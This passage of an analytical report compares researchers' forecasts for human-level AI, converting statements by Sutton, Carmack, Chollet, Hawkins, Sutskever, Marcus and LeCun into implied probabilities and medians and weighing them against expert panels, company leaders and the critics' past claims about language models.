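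The three researchers don't promise that any of this will reach human level. They call the steps a roadmap to a prototype, warn that "all research plans are suspect and provisional", and expect the last steps to change the most. They also say people can work on the steps out of order, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the plan is on schedule.

Sutton's own probabilities fit this caution. His 2015 forecast implies about a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2032, the latest year the plan covers. In the summer of 2022, he told an audience that the plan was "a direct run at this great prize" and put the chance of reaching it by 2030 at one in four.

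All three worked at DeepMind's Edmonton office, which the company later closed. In May 2023 Sutton announced a donor-funded nonprofit, Openmind Research, to carry out the plan, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023). He distinguished "tool AI", such as ChatGPT, from "agent AI", which learns from experience and pursues goals. He said tool AI can't become agent AI by chance, because making an agent "takes a lot of work". On this view, the date of human-level AI depends on how many people choose to do that work, and in 2023 he thought few people were doing it.

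### Keen Technologies and its 2030 target

In September 2023 Sutton partnered with John Carmack, the game programmer who had founded Keen Technologies the year before. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) gives their goal as "a genuine AI prototype by 2030", along with "AGI signs of life". Taproot Edmonton, a local news site, headlined its report *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023).

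A prototype with signs of life is much less than finished AGI, just as LeCun's small working version is less than human-level AI. The prototype was also stated as a goal, without a probability. At the launch Sutton said it was "truly audacious" for a small team to think it could compete with companies spending billions. He said his team thought it could, "or at least we can make a contribution".

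Carmack had explained his phrase "signs of life" in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, which Climateer Investing's *Far Beyond ChatGPT* (2023) dates to 2 February 2023. He meant a being that runs on computers and that most people recognize as intelligent, conscious and roughly on our level. It need not have had a large effect on the economy. Three or four years earlier, he had put the chance of this in 2030 at 50%. By 2023 he had raised it to perhaps 60%, and he put the chance for 2050 at 95%.

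Carmack's reasons differ from Sutton's. He thought researchers were about half a dozen insights away from matching biological agents, and that one person could write the program for AGI in a few tens of thousands of lines. He estimated that the instructions for a human brain take up only about 40 megabytes of DNA, and reasoned that the design can't be very complicated even if the grown brain is. He expected suitable hardware to be fairly common within a decade. The DNA argument is a reason to think the program is short, but a short program can still take a very long time to find.

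The two partners' forecasts were therefore far apart. Carmack gave a 60% chance for 2030, while Sutton had given 25% the year before for an event that sounds similar. Carmack's 95% for 2050 is higher than the 90% chance Sutton gave in his slides that AI would ever arrive. Their joint target does not show this disagreement, which is a good reason not to treat a company's target as the forecast of everyone who works there.

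Carmack clearly distinguished AGI arriving from Keen building it. His 60% estimate covered AGI built by anyone. He put his own odds at a couple of percent, said the investment "probably won't" pan out, and called it incredibly hubristic to claim he would beat OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese labs. He thought the bet was still justified because the prize was worth trillions. Founders who reason this way can expect AGI soon without expecting their own company to succeed.

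Thubron reported after the launch, in *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*, that Carmack still expected somebody to show AGI around 2030. Sutton left Keen in July 2026 after about three years there, three and a half years before the target. He spoke warmly of the company and told reporters in Shanghai that a separate organization would let him focus more closely on his own line of research.

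### Oak Lab's 20-watt agent

Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, who left Keen at the same time. They want to build an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) reports that the company calls this its "holy grail", and The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* describes it as a long-term goal, but neither article gives a deadline.

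The founders did discuss timing on a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In the transcript, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed says the goal is impossible with current technology, because just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks the right algorithms could make it possible in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036.

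Sutton supported this with the trend he had used in 2015. If computing improves twofold every 18 months, it improves about 100-fold in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 in 2036. Five years brings only a tenfold improvement, so to meet the early end of Javed's range, the agent would have to run on 200 watts today. The 2015 chart showed computing power per dollar, but the 20-watt goal requires computing power per watt to improve as fast. Javed believes the right algorithm could already get below 2,000 watts, though the company had barely started work when he said so.

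The goal specifies the agent's size and power use but not its intelligence, so they could reach it on time without building human-level AI. A trillion-parameter agent running on 20 watts could be less capable than a person, and the first human-level AI could need a power station.

Sutton's nearer target is continual deep learning, step two of the Alberta Plan. He considers it almost the most important step because it makes the others possible. Networks that learn from one new example at a time tend to lose what they knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. His proposed solution combines the separate step size for each weight with an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding units with random weights so that the network always has new ones to build on as it learns. Ordinary training then tests whether the new units are useful. Sutton hopes this combination will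 produce "massively superior" continual learning in "the next couple years", or by about 2028.

The founders had a financial reason to make all this sound close. Sutton mentioned on the podcast that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing, and Sequoia had also put money into Keen. But in Shanghai, while still raising money for Oak Lab, Sutton gave only a 10% chance of reaching, by 2030, the deep understanding he is looking for.

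Asked there about the next ten years, he predicted that within eight years the industry would accept learning from experience as widely as it now accepts language models. That means by 2034, at least four years after LeCun expects a new approach to have replaced the current one. Sutton counted LeCun's company among those already working on learning from experience, so the two may be expecting much the same change. He also said on the podcast that if everything went right, Oak Lab would have an agent that never stops learning, forms its own abstractions and plans with them. He called this "sort of true intelligence" but gave no date for it.

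## Forecasts by other critics who propose their own designs

Sutton has repeated one forecast, with odds, for eleven years. The other critics with their own designs have mostly just given a number of years in an interview. François Chollet and Jeff Hawkins give the shortest timelines. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a range whose upper end is four times its lower end. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized language models since 2019, mostly predicts dates by which AGI will not arrive.

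### François Chollet: from ten years to five

In 2025 Chollet cut his estimate for AGI from about ten years away to about five, or around 2030. If he still held the old estimate in 2024, his expected date moved about four years earlier, from 2034, and the passing of time accounts for only one year of the cut.

Chollet was already arguing for program synthesis when he talked to Patel in 2024. That year he also complained that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. The remark is a claim about what would have happened without OpenAI, but readers could mistake it for a new forecast because TechRadar reprinted it in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). Combined with an estimate that AGI was ten years away in 2024, it implies that without OpenAI the field could have been within five years of AGI by then, or already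 there.

He probably shortened his forecast because he saw the field changing. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his argument that the period of simply making models bigger is over, and that researchers are turning to systems that adapt to new problems and work out their own solutions, much as a programmer does. He had been asking for something close to this. He also believes the big AI companies are working on program synthesis themselves, though none has confirmed it. If they are, his five-year forecast may not depend on his own company, Ndea.

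The new date still depends on two strong assumptions, that program synthesis is what AI needs to reach AGI and that somebody will make the search for programs practical within five years. Chollet's criticisms of language models support neither assumption, so a reader could accept all of them and still expect AGI in 2060.

Chollet discussed his plans again on 27 March 2026, in Lightcone's podcast episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), as he launched a third version of his ARC test. According to Summify's automated summary of what appears to be the same conversation, he described scaling language models as possibly "suboptimal" and program synthesis as a more efficient path. If the summary is accurate, this is a milder criticism than saying that language models can't reach human-level AI, because a less efficient approach could still get there first if companies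 spend enough on it.

He gave his estimate of about 2030 before language-model systems began to do well on the third test, and he doesn't seem to have given a new one since. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that test in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Such results are the most likely to change his estimate.

### Jeff Hawkins: "a few years, optimistically"

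Hawkins has said that Numenta, the company he co-founded, won't need decades to create a machine that can think like a human. He called it "a matter of a few years, optimistically", and said he thought this was possible. He didn't use the term AGI, but a machine that thinks like a human is close to what this report means by human-level AI, unless that term also covers the ability to do physical work.

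The forecast is for "a few years", but the original date of the remark is uncertain. People were quoting it by 2025, so the few years would end by about 2030 even if the remark was new then, and they may already have ended if it was much older.

The words "optimistically" and "possible" make this a best case, like LeCun's five to ten years. LeCun added that his best case almost certainly wouldn't happen, while Hawkins's remark includes no such warning. The 2025 paper on Monty, which Hawkins co-wrote, is far more cautious. It gives no date for anything like human thought, so we can't tell from it whether he has revised his forecast, but Monty's tests on household objects show how much work would have to be done in those few years.

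### Ilya Sutskever: five to twenty years

Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, when he left and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that has raised $3 billion. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel published on 25 November 2025, he estimated that a system that can learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away, or between 2030 and 2045.

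He criticizes language models less strongly than LeCun or Sutton do. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expects another age of research from 2026. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do. He later clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing.

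The clearest gap Sutskever sees is in generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He is puzzled that models do so well on tests but so much worse in practical use, and suspects that the cause is either the way companies use reinforcement learning or a poor choice of training data. He also described a man with brain damage who could no longer feel emotions and took hours to decide which socks to wear. He asked whether machine learning lacks something that serves the purpose of emotion in people, roughly a sense of whether a decision is going well before the result is known.

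He says his company is working on the missing part but won't say how, so outsiders can't compare his range with a research plan, as they can compare Sutton's odds with the Alberta Plan. It is also unclear how much of the range depends on his own idea working. The latest date might be his guess for the field if his idea fails.

A system that learns as well as a person might start out unable to do most jobs and have to learn them one at a time. Human-level AI, in the sense used here, could therefore come somewhat later than such a system, though perhaps not much later, since many copies of the system could learn different jobs at once.

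His earlier public position sounded more urgent. In July 2023, when OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence, he co-signed a statement that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. That was only a claim of possibility, and the range he gave in 2025 starts at 2030, so the two statements are just about compatible and don't prove that he changed his mind. But his current view that 2045 is a reasonable answer at least gives more weight to a long wait than the announcement did.

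### Gary Marcus: this century, but not next year

Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the older method of programming explicit symbols and rules. In *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a 2026 World Science Festival conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, he traced this view to experiments he published in 1998. He trained neural networks to repeat binary numbers, but showed them only odd ones. The networks could repeat new odd numbers but failed on even ones. A symbolic program would store the rule "output equals input" and apply it to any number. Marcus has no single design comparable to JEPA or OaK, so his forecast dates cover a family of designs.

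Marcus made his longest-range forecast in early 2023, in *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, a written debate with the IBM software designer Grady Booch. He expected AGI eventually, "quite possibly before the end of this century", and meant by it an intelligence as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person's. He argued that 75 years should be enough to build one, because even if the field needs seven more discoveries and makes one a decade, that would take 70 years.

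The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of seven is a guess. Marcus admits in the same debate that nobody knows how many new ideas are needed or when they will come. LeCun gave the same reason in 2022 for refusing to name a date. Marcus relied more on history. Biologists long thought genes were made of protein. After Oswald Avery identified DNA in 1944, they found its structure in nine years and a way to copy it in the laboratory in under forty. This example shows how fast a field can move once it has the right idea, but it doesn't help predict how long the wrong idea will last.

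Booch also thinks language models are the wrong approach, and has dabbled in his own architecture, Self, which borrows from several older theories of the mind. But he expects AGI to take a few generations. He argued that researchers keep believing they have found the right architecture, then discovering how much more there is to do. For example, they have mapped every neuron in a common worm but still can't build an artificial worm that matches the real one. He and Marcus may disagree less than they think, because three generations of 25 years, counted from 2023, would end in 2098, when Marcus's 75 years also end.

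Since then Marcus has mainly ruled out the near future:

- In early 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, he saw "almost zero chance" of AGI in the next two to three years (Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*).
- In his predictions for 2026, he wrote that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027 (Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*).
- In December 2026 he told a conference in Dubai that his number one prediction was no AGI in 2027, as Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reported.

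All three periods end at about the same time, in late 2027 or early 2028. In early 2025 he ruled out as much as three years, but by December 2026 he was ruling out little more than one. He may simply prefer to make predictions for the coming year. Still, none of these statements covers the end of 2028.

Marcus hasn't joined the researchers who now expect very short timelines. In November 2026, a Defense One headline quoted experts as saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*). A few weeks later, Marcus made the opposite his top prediction. He doesn't seem to treat his doubts as a reason to relax, however (PBS News (2026), in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*).

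### What Marcus's bets reveal

Marcus has tried several times to bet on his views. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2029. In 2024 he offered Musk another, for $1 million, against Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Musk didn't accept either bet.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a bet with Marcus at 10:1 odds, using criteria from two of Marcus's essays. If AI can do at least eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. If p is the chance that AI can do at least eight of the tasks by then, Marcus breaks even when 2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), which makes p about 91%.

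Marcus's side of the bet is a good one for anybody who thinks the chance is below 91%, so his acceptance is very little evidence of his own estimate. His "almost zero" from a few months later is much stronger evidence, though it was about AGI and not these ten tasks. Brundage's offer is more informative than Marcus's acceptance, because if Brundage cared only about money, he should have offered those odds only if he was more than 91% sure. He may have had other reasons, such as the publicity.

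Marcus gives no date in these bets for when he expects neurosymbolic AI to succeed. His closest forecast, made in the debate with Booch, is that a substantial part of AI research would be looking beyond language models within five years, or by 2028. LeCun expects that shift at roughly the same time, between 2028 and 2030, but of the two, only he has suggested that human-level AI might follow within a decade.

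Marcus's recent remarks conflict on whether the turn has begun. In Dubai he complained that venture capital had confined AI research to language models for five years, and said a market crash might help the alternatives. But he told Greene that most of the progress in the last couple of years had come from symbolic tools that companies put around their language models. He described Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, as neurosymbolic and as the most impressive system he had seen. On that view, the language model companies are already building a version of his design, and both sides would say they had been right if the companies reached AGI with it.

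Marcus still thinks it is hard to get a machine to form a world model of something new just by observing it, and he says nobody really knows how to do it. His children did this with Harry Potter. They understood that people can fly on broomsticks in that world but not in this one, and they could work out what else would follow. His view that the problem is unsolved would explain why he hasn't announced an earlier date for human-level AI, despite praising Claude Code.

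### How far apart the dates are

| Critic | When | Event | Forecast | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | 2025 | AGI | About five years | About 2030 |
| Hawkins | By 2025 | Machine that thinks like a human | A few years, optimistically | About 2030 at the latest |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | System that learns as well as a person | Five to twenty years | 2030–2045 |
| Marcus | Early 2023 | AGI | Quite possibly this century | By 2100 |
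| Marcus | December 2026 | AGI | Not in 2027 | 2028 or later |
| Booch | Early 2023 | AGI | A few generations | Around 2100 |

These dates run from about 2030 to around the end of the century. Several are near 2030, as is LeCun's best case from January 2025, but this is partly a coincidence because the estimates are of different kinds. Chollet's 2030 is a rough single estimate, Sutskever's is the early end of a range, and Hawkins's and LeCun's assume that things go well. Sutton gave human-level AI a 25% chance by 2030 in his earlier forecasts and 10% in July 2026.

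Of the seven critics covered so far, only Sutton has put percentages on his dates. Marcus's "almost zero" comes closest among the others, but it applies only to a period of two or three years. Sutskever could be nearly certain of his range or consider it only 50% likely, and Chollet's five years could be a median or an offhand guess.

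## How to put the forecasts on one scale

Sutton gives percentages, so a reader can compare his forecast with a survey as it stands. The other critics use phrases like "a few years, optimistically", and turning these into probabilities takes some guesswork. The following steps at least show where the guesses are:

1. Name the event in the forecaster's own words, and note whether it is easier or harder than human-level AI.
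2. Record when the forecaster said it, and convert "in five years" into a calendar year.
3. Write down any condition, along with anything the forecaster said about how likely it is.
4. Turn the range into probabilities, with at least the chance by one date and a median date.
5. Mark every value you had to guess.

Naming the event being forecast matters because critics often talk about something short of human-level AI. LeCun thinks the hardest problem is reaching the intelligence of a dog, according to the description of The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview. If he is right, human-level AI might follow dog-level AI fairly soon. Someone who thinks abstract thought is the hard part would add many more years to the date for dog-level AI.

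The month of a forecast matters because a forecaster's view can change within a year. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected human-level AGI in "five to 10 years", which means 2031 to 2036. By October, he expected AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

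People can easily drop the conditions on a forecast when they repeat it. For example, BestHub calls LeCun's five to ten years a "more aggressive" horizon than his earlier estimate of decades, but doesn't mention that five to ten years was probably his best case.

### A worked example

That best case is a good test of the procedure because an ordinary reading of it is badly wrong. The event is human-level AI. The date of the remark is uncertain, but people were quoting it by 2025, and counting from that year gives 2030 to 2035. The condition is that everything goes great, which he said almost certainly would not happen.

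LeCun's range assumes everything goes great, so its midpoint, around 2032 or 2033, is not his median. If human-level AI arrives by 2035 only when everything goes great, the chance of it arriving by then is about the same as the chance of everything going great. That makes 2035 an early percentile of his forecast, meaning he thinks human-level AI probably won't have arrived by then.

How early depends on what he meant by "almost certainly". Read literally, the phrase leaves a chance of at most 10%, but it could leave 25% if he was being modest and thought that fairly good luck might be enough.

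Calculating a median also requires an assumption about what happens after 2035. The simplest is that human-level AI can't arrive before 2030, and that in each five-year period from then on, it has the same chance of arriving if it hasn't already. On the literal reading, the chance that it still hasn't arrived is 90% in 2035 and 81% in 2040. That chance falls to 50% after n periods, where 0.9ⁿ = 0.5. This gives an n of about 6.6, or 33 years, so the median is 2063. On the loose reading, 0.75ⁿ = 0.5 gives an n of about 2.4, or 12 years, so the median is 2042.

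| Reading | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition ignored | Near 100% | Near 100% | 2032–2033 |
| "Almost certainly" taken loosely | 25% | 44% | 2042 |
| "Almost certainly" taken literally | 10% | 19% | 2063 |

The assumption about later years matters as much as the choice of reading. If the yearly chance instead rises steadily from zero in 2030, because research builds on itself and computing gets cheaper, the medians become 2038 and 2043, so the same remark supports any median from 2038 to 2063.

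LeCun's other statements narrow the range a little. In March 2025 he thought human-level AI might come within a decade or so, which supports the early end. His lecture at Brown in April 2026 suggests a later date. A median in the early 2040s fits his statements as a whole reasonably well, but he has never given a median and might reject this one.

### The critics' forecasts in one table

The same steps produce the table below, in which a dagger (†) marks a cell that contains interpretation.

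| Critic | Statement date | Event | Condition | Range | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | By 2025† | Human-level AI | Everything goes great | 2030–2035† | 2038–2063† |
| LeCun | March 2025 | Human-level AI | None stated | Perhaps within a decade or so | 2035 or later† |
| Sutton | July 2026 | Deep understanding of intelligence, taken as human-level AI† | None stated | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | 2040 |
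| Chollet | 2025 | AGI | Program synthesis is the key† | About 2030 | 2030 or later† |
| Hawkins | By 2025† | Machine that thinks like a human | Things go well† | By about 2030† | About 2037† |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | System that learns as well as a person | None stated | 2030–2045 | 2035–2043† |
| Marcus | Early 2023 and December 2026 | AGI | None stated | After 2027, quite possibly by 2100 | 2059–2083† |
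| Booch | Early 2023 | AGI | None stated | A few generations | About 2098† |

Every row contains at least one guess. Sutton is the only critic who stated a median, and even his may be for when people will understand intelligence, rather than when they will build it.

Hawkins's median comes from reading his "few years" as at most five and giving him a 25% chance of success by then. The literal 10% used for LeCun seems too low for Hawkins, who never said his best case was unlikely. If the yearly chance of success stays constant from 2025, the cumulative probability reaches 50% in 2037.

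Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years is so wide that its middle is hard to locate. Ten years is twice the lower figure and half the upper one, which suggests 2035. But people who give a range often leave out the possibility that the work stalls. If he gives the range only a 60% chance, spread evenly across those years, and puts the other 40% after 2045, his median is 2043.

To convert Marcus's forecast, we mainly have to guess what probability he meant by "quite possibly." If he meant a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2100, and the yearly chance is constant from 2028, the median is 2083. If he meant 80%, the median is 2059, which is 24 years earlier.

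Chollet's "about five years" may only be how long he thinks the work will take if program synthesis is what AI needs. If his estimate is conditional in this way, his overall median is later than 2030, unless he thinks another approach could reach human-level AI just as fast. How much later depends on how sure he is of program synthesis, and he hasn't given a probability for that.

### What other forecasters expect

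A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gives later dates than most of the critics. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May of that year. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as a human costs to employ.

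The panel's dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance to 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance to 2065 or earlier.

Multiplying the experts' chances by the 80% removes the condition and gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Interpolation puts the unconditional median, the date by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not, at about 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two different questions, but the date is clearly later than 2050.

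The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the other extreme. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

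These dates had recently moved a lot. In August, the group's most bullish member gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, which measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7-fold. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of that large a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. But much of the change in dates depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

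Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. In November 2026 Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, by which he means a system that can do the kinds of cognitive task people typically can. That is a much lower bar than beating top professionals in every office job. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, reported that Hassabis expects a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain in two to three years. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five. He gave no probability, so his median could be anywhere in the two-to-three-year range or later.

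### Short compared with whom?

Most of the critics expect human-level AI sooner than the expert panel, whose unconditional median is about 2057. The implied medians for Chollet, Hawkins, Sutskever and Sutton fall between about 2030 and 2043, and the best guess for LeCun seems to be the early 2040s. Only Marcus's and Booch's forecasts are clearly later than the panel's.

Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A system could learn as well as a person, which is what Sutskever forecasts, years before it was cheap and skilled enough to meet the panel's criteria. LeCun's definition may be harder to meet than the panel's, since he expects human-level AI to clear the dinner table and the panel's question covers only non-physical work. If the panel had answered his question, its date might have been later.

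The critics have longer timelines than the people running AI companies. Sutton gives a 10% chance by 2030, while Legg gives 65% before 2028. Even LeCun's best case starts in 2030, after Hassabis's whole range ends in 2029.

This contrast is recent. In January 2026 Hassabis gave a range of five to ten years, the same as LeCun's best case, but for Hassabis it was apparently the expected outcome. The two men differed then more in confidence than in dates. Nine months later Hassabis had brought the late end of his range forward by about seven years. Chollet and Sutskever made their forecasts in 2025, so they may also have changed their minds since.

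So whether the critics' dates should count as early depends on which baseline is more trustworthy. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat less so, and company leaders slightly faster progress. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054, but OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to one in September 2026.

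Experts in the panel's own survey expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours.

Todd sits on the same panel, and he admits that his forecasts were mostly too slow. His comparison is still a limited guide to human-level AI. It covers a short period of unusually fast progress and relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters also expected little effect on employment or GDP by now, and they were right. Forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics may not be underestimating progress towards AI that can do every job.

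Todd suggests a rough correction for company leaders' forecasts: assume that what they expect in six months will take six to eighteen months. Applying the same factors to Hassabis's two to three years gives two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. This is only an illustration, because Todd's rule is for much shorter forecasts, but the range overlaps with Chollet's and Sutskever's dates. The panel's median is probably too late, given its recent errors. If so, the critics' timelines are less unusual than they seem when compared with that median.

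### Adding up rival plans

Chollet, Hawkins, LeCun and Sutton propose different routes to human-level AI, so the table does not show several experts independently confirming a date in the 2030s or early 2040s, though it can give that impression. If each is claiming that only his route will work, at most one of them can be right. At least three of the dates then belong to plans that will fail, and it makes little difference how carefully anyone estimated them.

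The chance that at least one of the four plans works can be much higher than the chance that any particular one does. Suppose a reader gives each a 5% chance of reaching human-level AI by 2040. If their successes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, which leaves about a 19% chance that at least one works.

If at most one plan can work, the four chances add up to 20%. So the critics' disagreement hardly changes the total when the individual chances are small. But it does limit how confident they can all be. If each gave his own plan a 50% chance and said that no other plan could work, the chances would add up to 200%, so at least some of the critics would be overconfident.

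In practice, the plans needn't exclude each other. LeCun could build a human-level system with a world model and still be wrong that nothing else would have worked. Somebody might also combine two of the designs, for example by giving one of Sutton's agents a world model that predicts abstract descriptions, as JEPA does. Both plans would then have been partly right, and a reader who counted only complete successes would have underestimated the total.

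We can reasonably assume that the plans succeed or fail independently where they face different problems. LeCun has to stop his networks from giving every input the same description, and Sutton has to keep his from forgetting what they have learned. Chollet needs a way to search through possible programs in a practical amount of time. Hawkins has to get from recognizing household objects to abstract thought. If one of them failed at his problem, we would learn little about the others' chances.

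But some obstacles could stop all four. A system may need to invent its own abstractions and use them to plan over months, and researchers may not find a way to make it do that by 2040. Human-level intelligence may require something none of the critics has thought of. A collapse in investment could also leave every small laboratory without funding, even if the ideas were sound.

Let b be the chance that some obstacle stops all four plans, and let s be the chance that each plan works if there is no such obstacle. If the plans are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one works is (1 − b) × (1 − (1 − s)⁴). In the table, b varies while each plan's overall chance of working, (1 − b) × s, stays at 5%.

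| Chance of a shared obstacle | Each plan's chance without it | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 80% | 25% | 14% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |
| 95% | 100% | 5% |

In the last row the plans stand or fall together, so having four of them is no better than having one.

A shared obstacle also limits how much extra plans can help. Ten independent plans with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance of at least one success. If each plan still has a 5% chance overall, but there is an 80% chance that a shared obstacle stops them all, ten plans give only 19%, and no number of plans could give more than 20%. Counting startups is therefore a poor way to estimate how soon a successor design will work. Asking whether they all depend on solving the same problem is more useful.

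The 5% is only an example, and a reader should set a separate figure for each plan. FutureSearch offers some evidence about the early stages of LeCun's plan. Its median date for AMI Labs' first public product or model is May 2028, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. It gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the best language models on a recognized benchmark before 2028, most likely in an area where language models are weak, such as planning from video. The forecaster admits to believing in language models, which may make these numbers too low.

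Winning one benchmark is far easier than reaching human-level AI. If AMI releases its first model in May 2028, it will have less than seven years before 2035, when LeCun's best case ends, so even a 5% chance that the company succeeds by then seems generous. The design's chance should be somewhat higher, because other laboratories are also building world models and one of them could succeed even if AMI fails.

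## How the critics' earlier claims and projects have turned out

Hardly any of the critics' own deadlines have passed. LeCun hopes industry will use AMI Labs' model in 2027, Sutton and his colleagues are four years into a five-to-ten-year plan, and Chollet expects AGI around 2030. But the critics have also said for years that language models can't do certain things, and several of those claims have since proved right or wrong.

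Critics' claims about language models should be scored separately from their forecasts for their own designs. LeCun could be wrong that language models can't do mathematics and still be right that JEPA will be running a factory in 2027, or the other way round. The factory forecast depends on JEPA itself, on how fast a small company can work, and on problems nobody has met yet, none of which affect whether language models can do mathematics.

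### Claims about what language models can't do

LeCun made one of the clearest claims in January 2022, when he told Lex Fridman that if you push a table, the object on it moves too, that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would therefore never learn it. By 2023 chatbots could correctly answer what happens to the object. He seems to have underestimated how much a model could learn from text. People write enough about trays, carts and removal vans for a model to work out the answer. Answering a question about a table is still a long way from being able to move one, but his claim was about what a model could learn from text.

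In his Harvard slides of March 2024, LeCun listed mathematics and reasoning among the things language models were not good for. His claim about mathematics failed in under three years. In 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In November of that year Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model, Claude, and guided the approach until near the end.

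The exception LeCun now makes for mathematics and coding may well be justified, but he made it after language models had become good at both, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

Marcus put a list of five tasks into the bet he offered Elon Musk in 2022. He predicted that in 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to do the following:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- answer questions reliably about a novel
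- cook competently in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- translate any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Musk would have won if AI managed three of the five tasks. AI already seems close to managing the last one, because a model that can help write 17 million lines of Lean can probably translate most published proofs, though translating "any" proof is a strict test. AI does not yet seem close to managing the kitchen task. The other three are harder to score because much depends on how words like "reliably" and "bug-free" are interpreted.

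Marcus has a better record on timing. He offered to bet against Musk's prediction of superhuman AI by the end of 2025, and he was right. He deserves credit for being more accurate than Musk, but less relative to forecasters in general, since most of them also expected it to take longer.

A few famous claims aren't enough to estimate how often a critic was right. People remember the "GPT-5000" remark because it was so wrong, and a complete list of LeCun's claims from 2022 would probably show a better record.

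### The ARC-AGI scores

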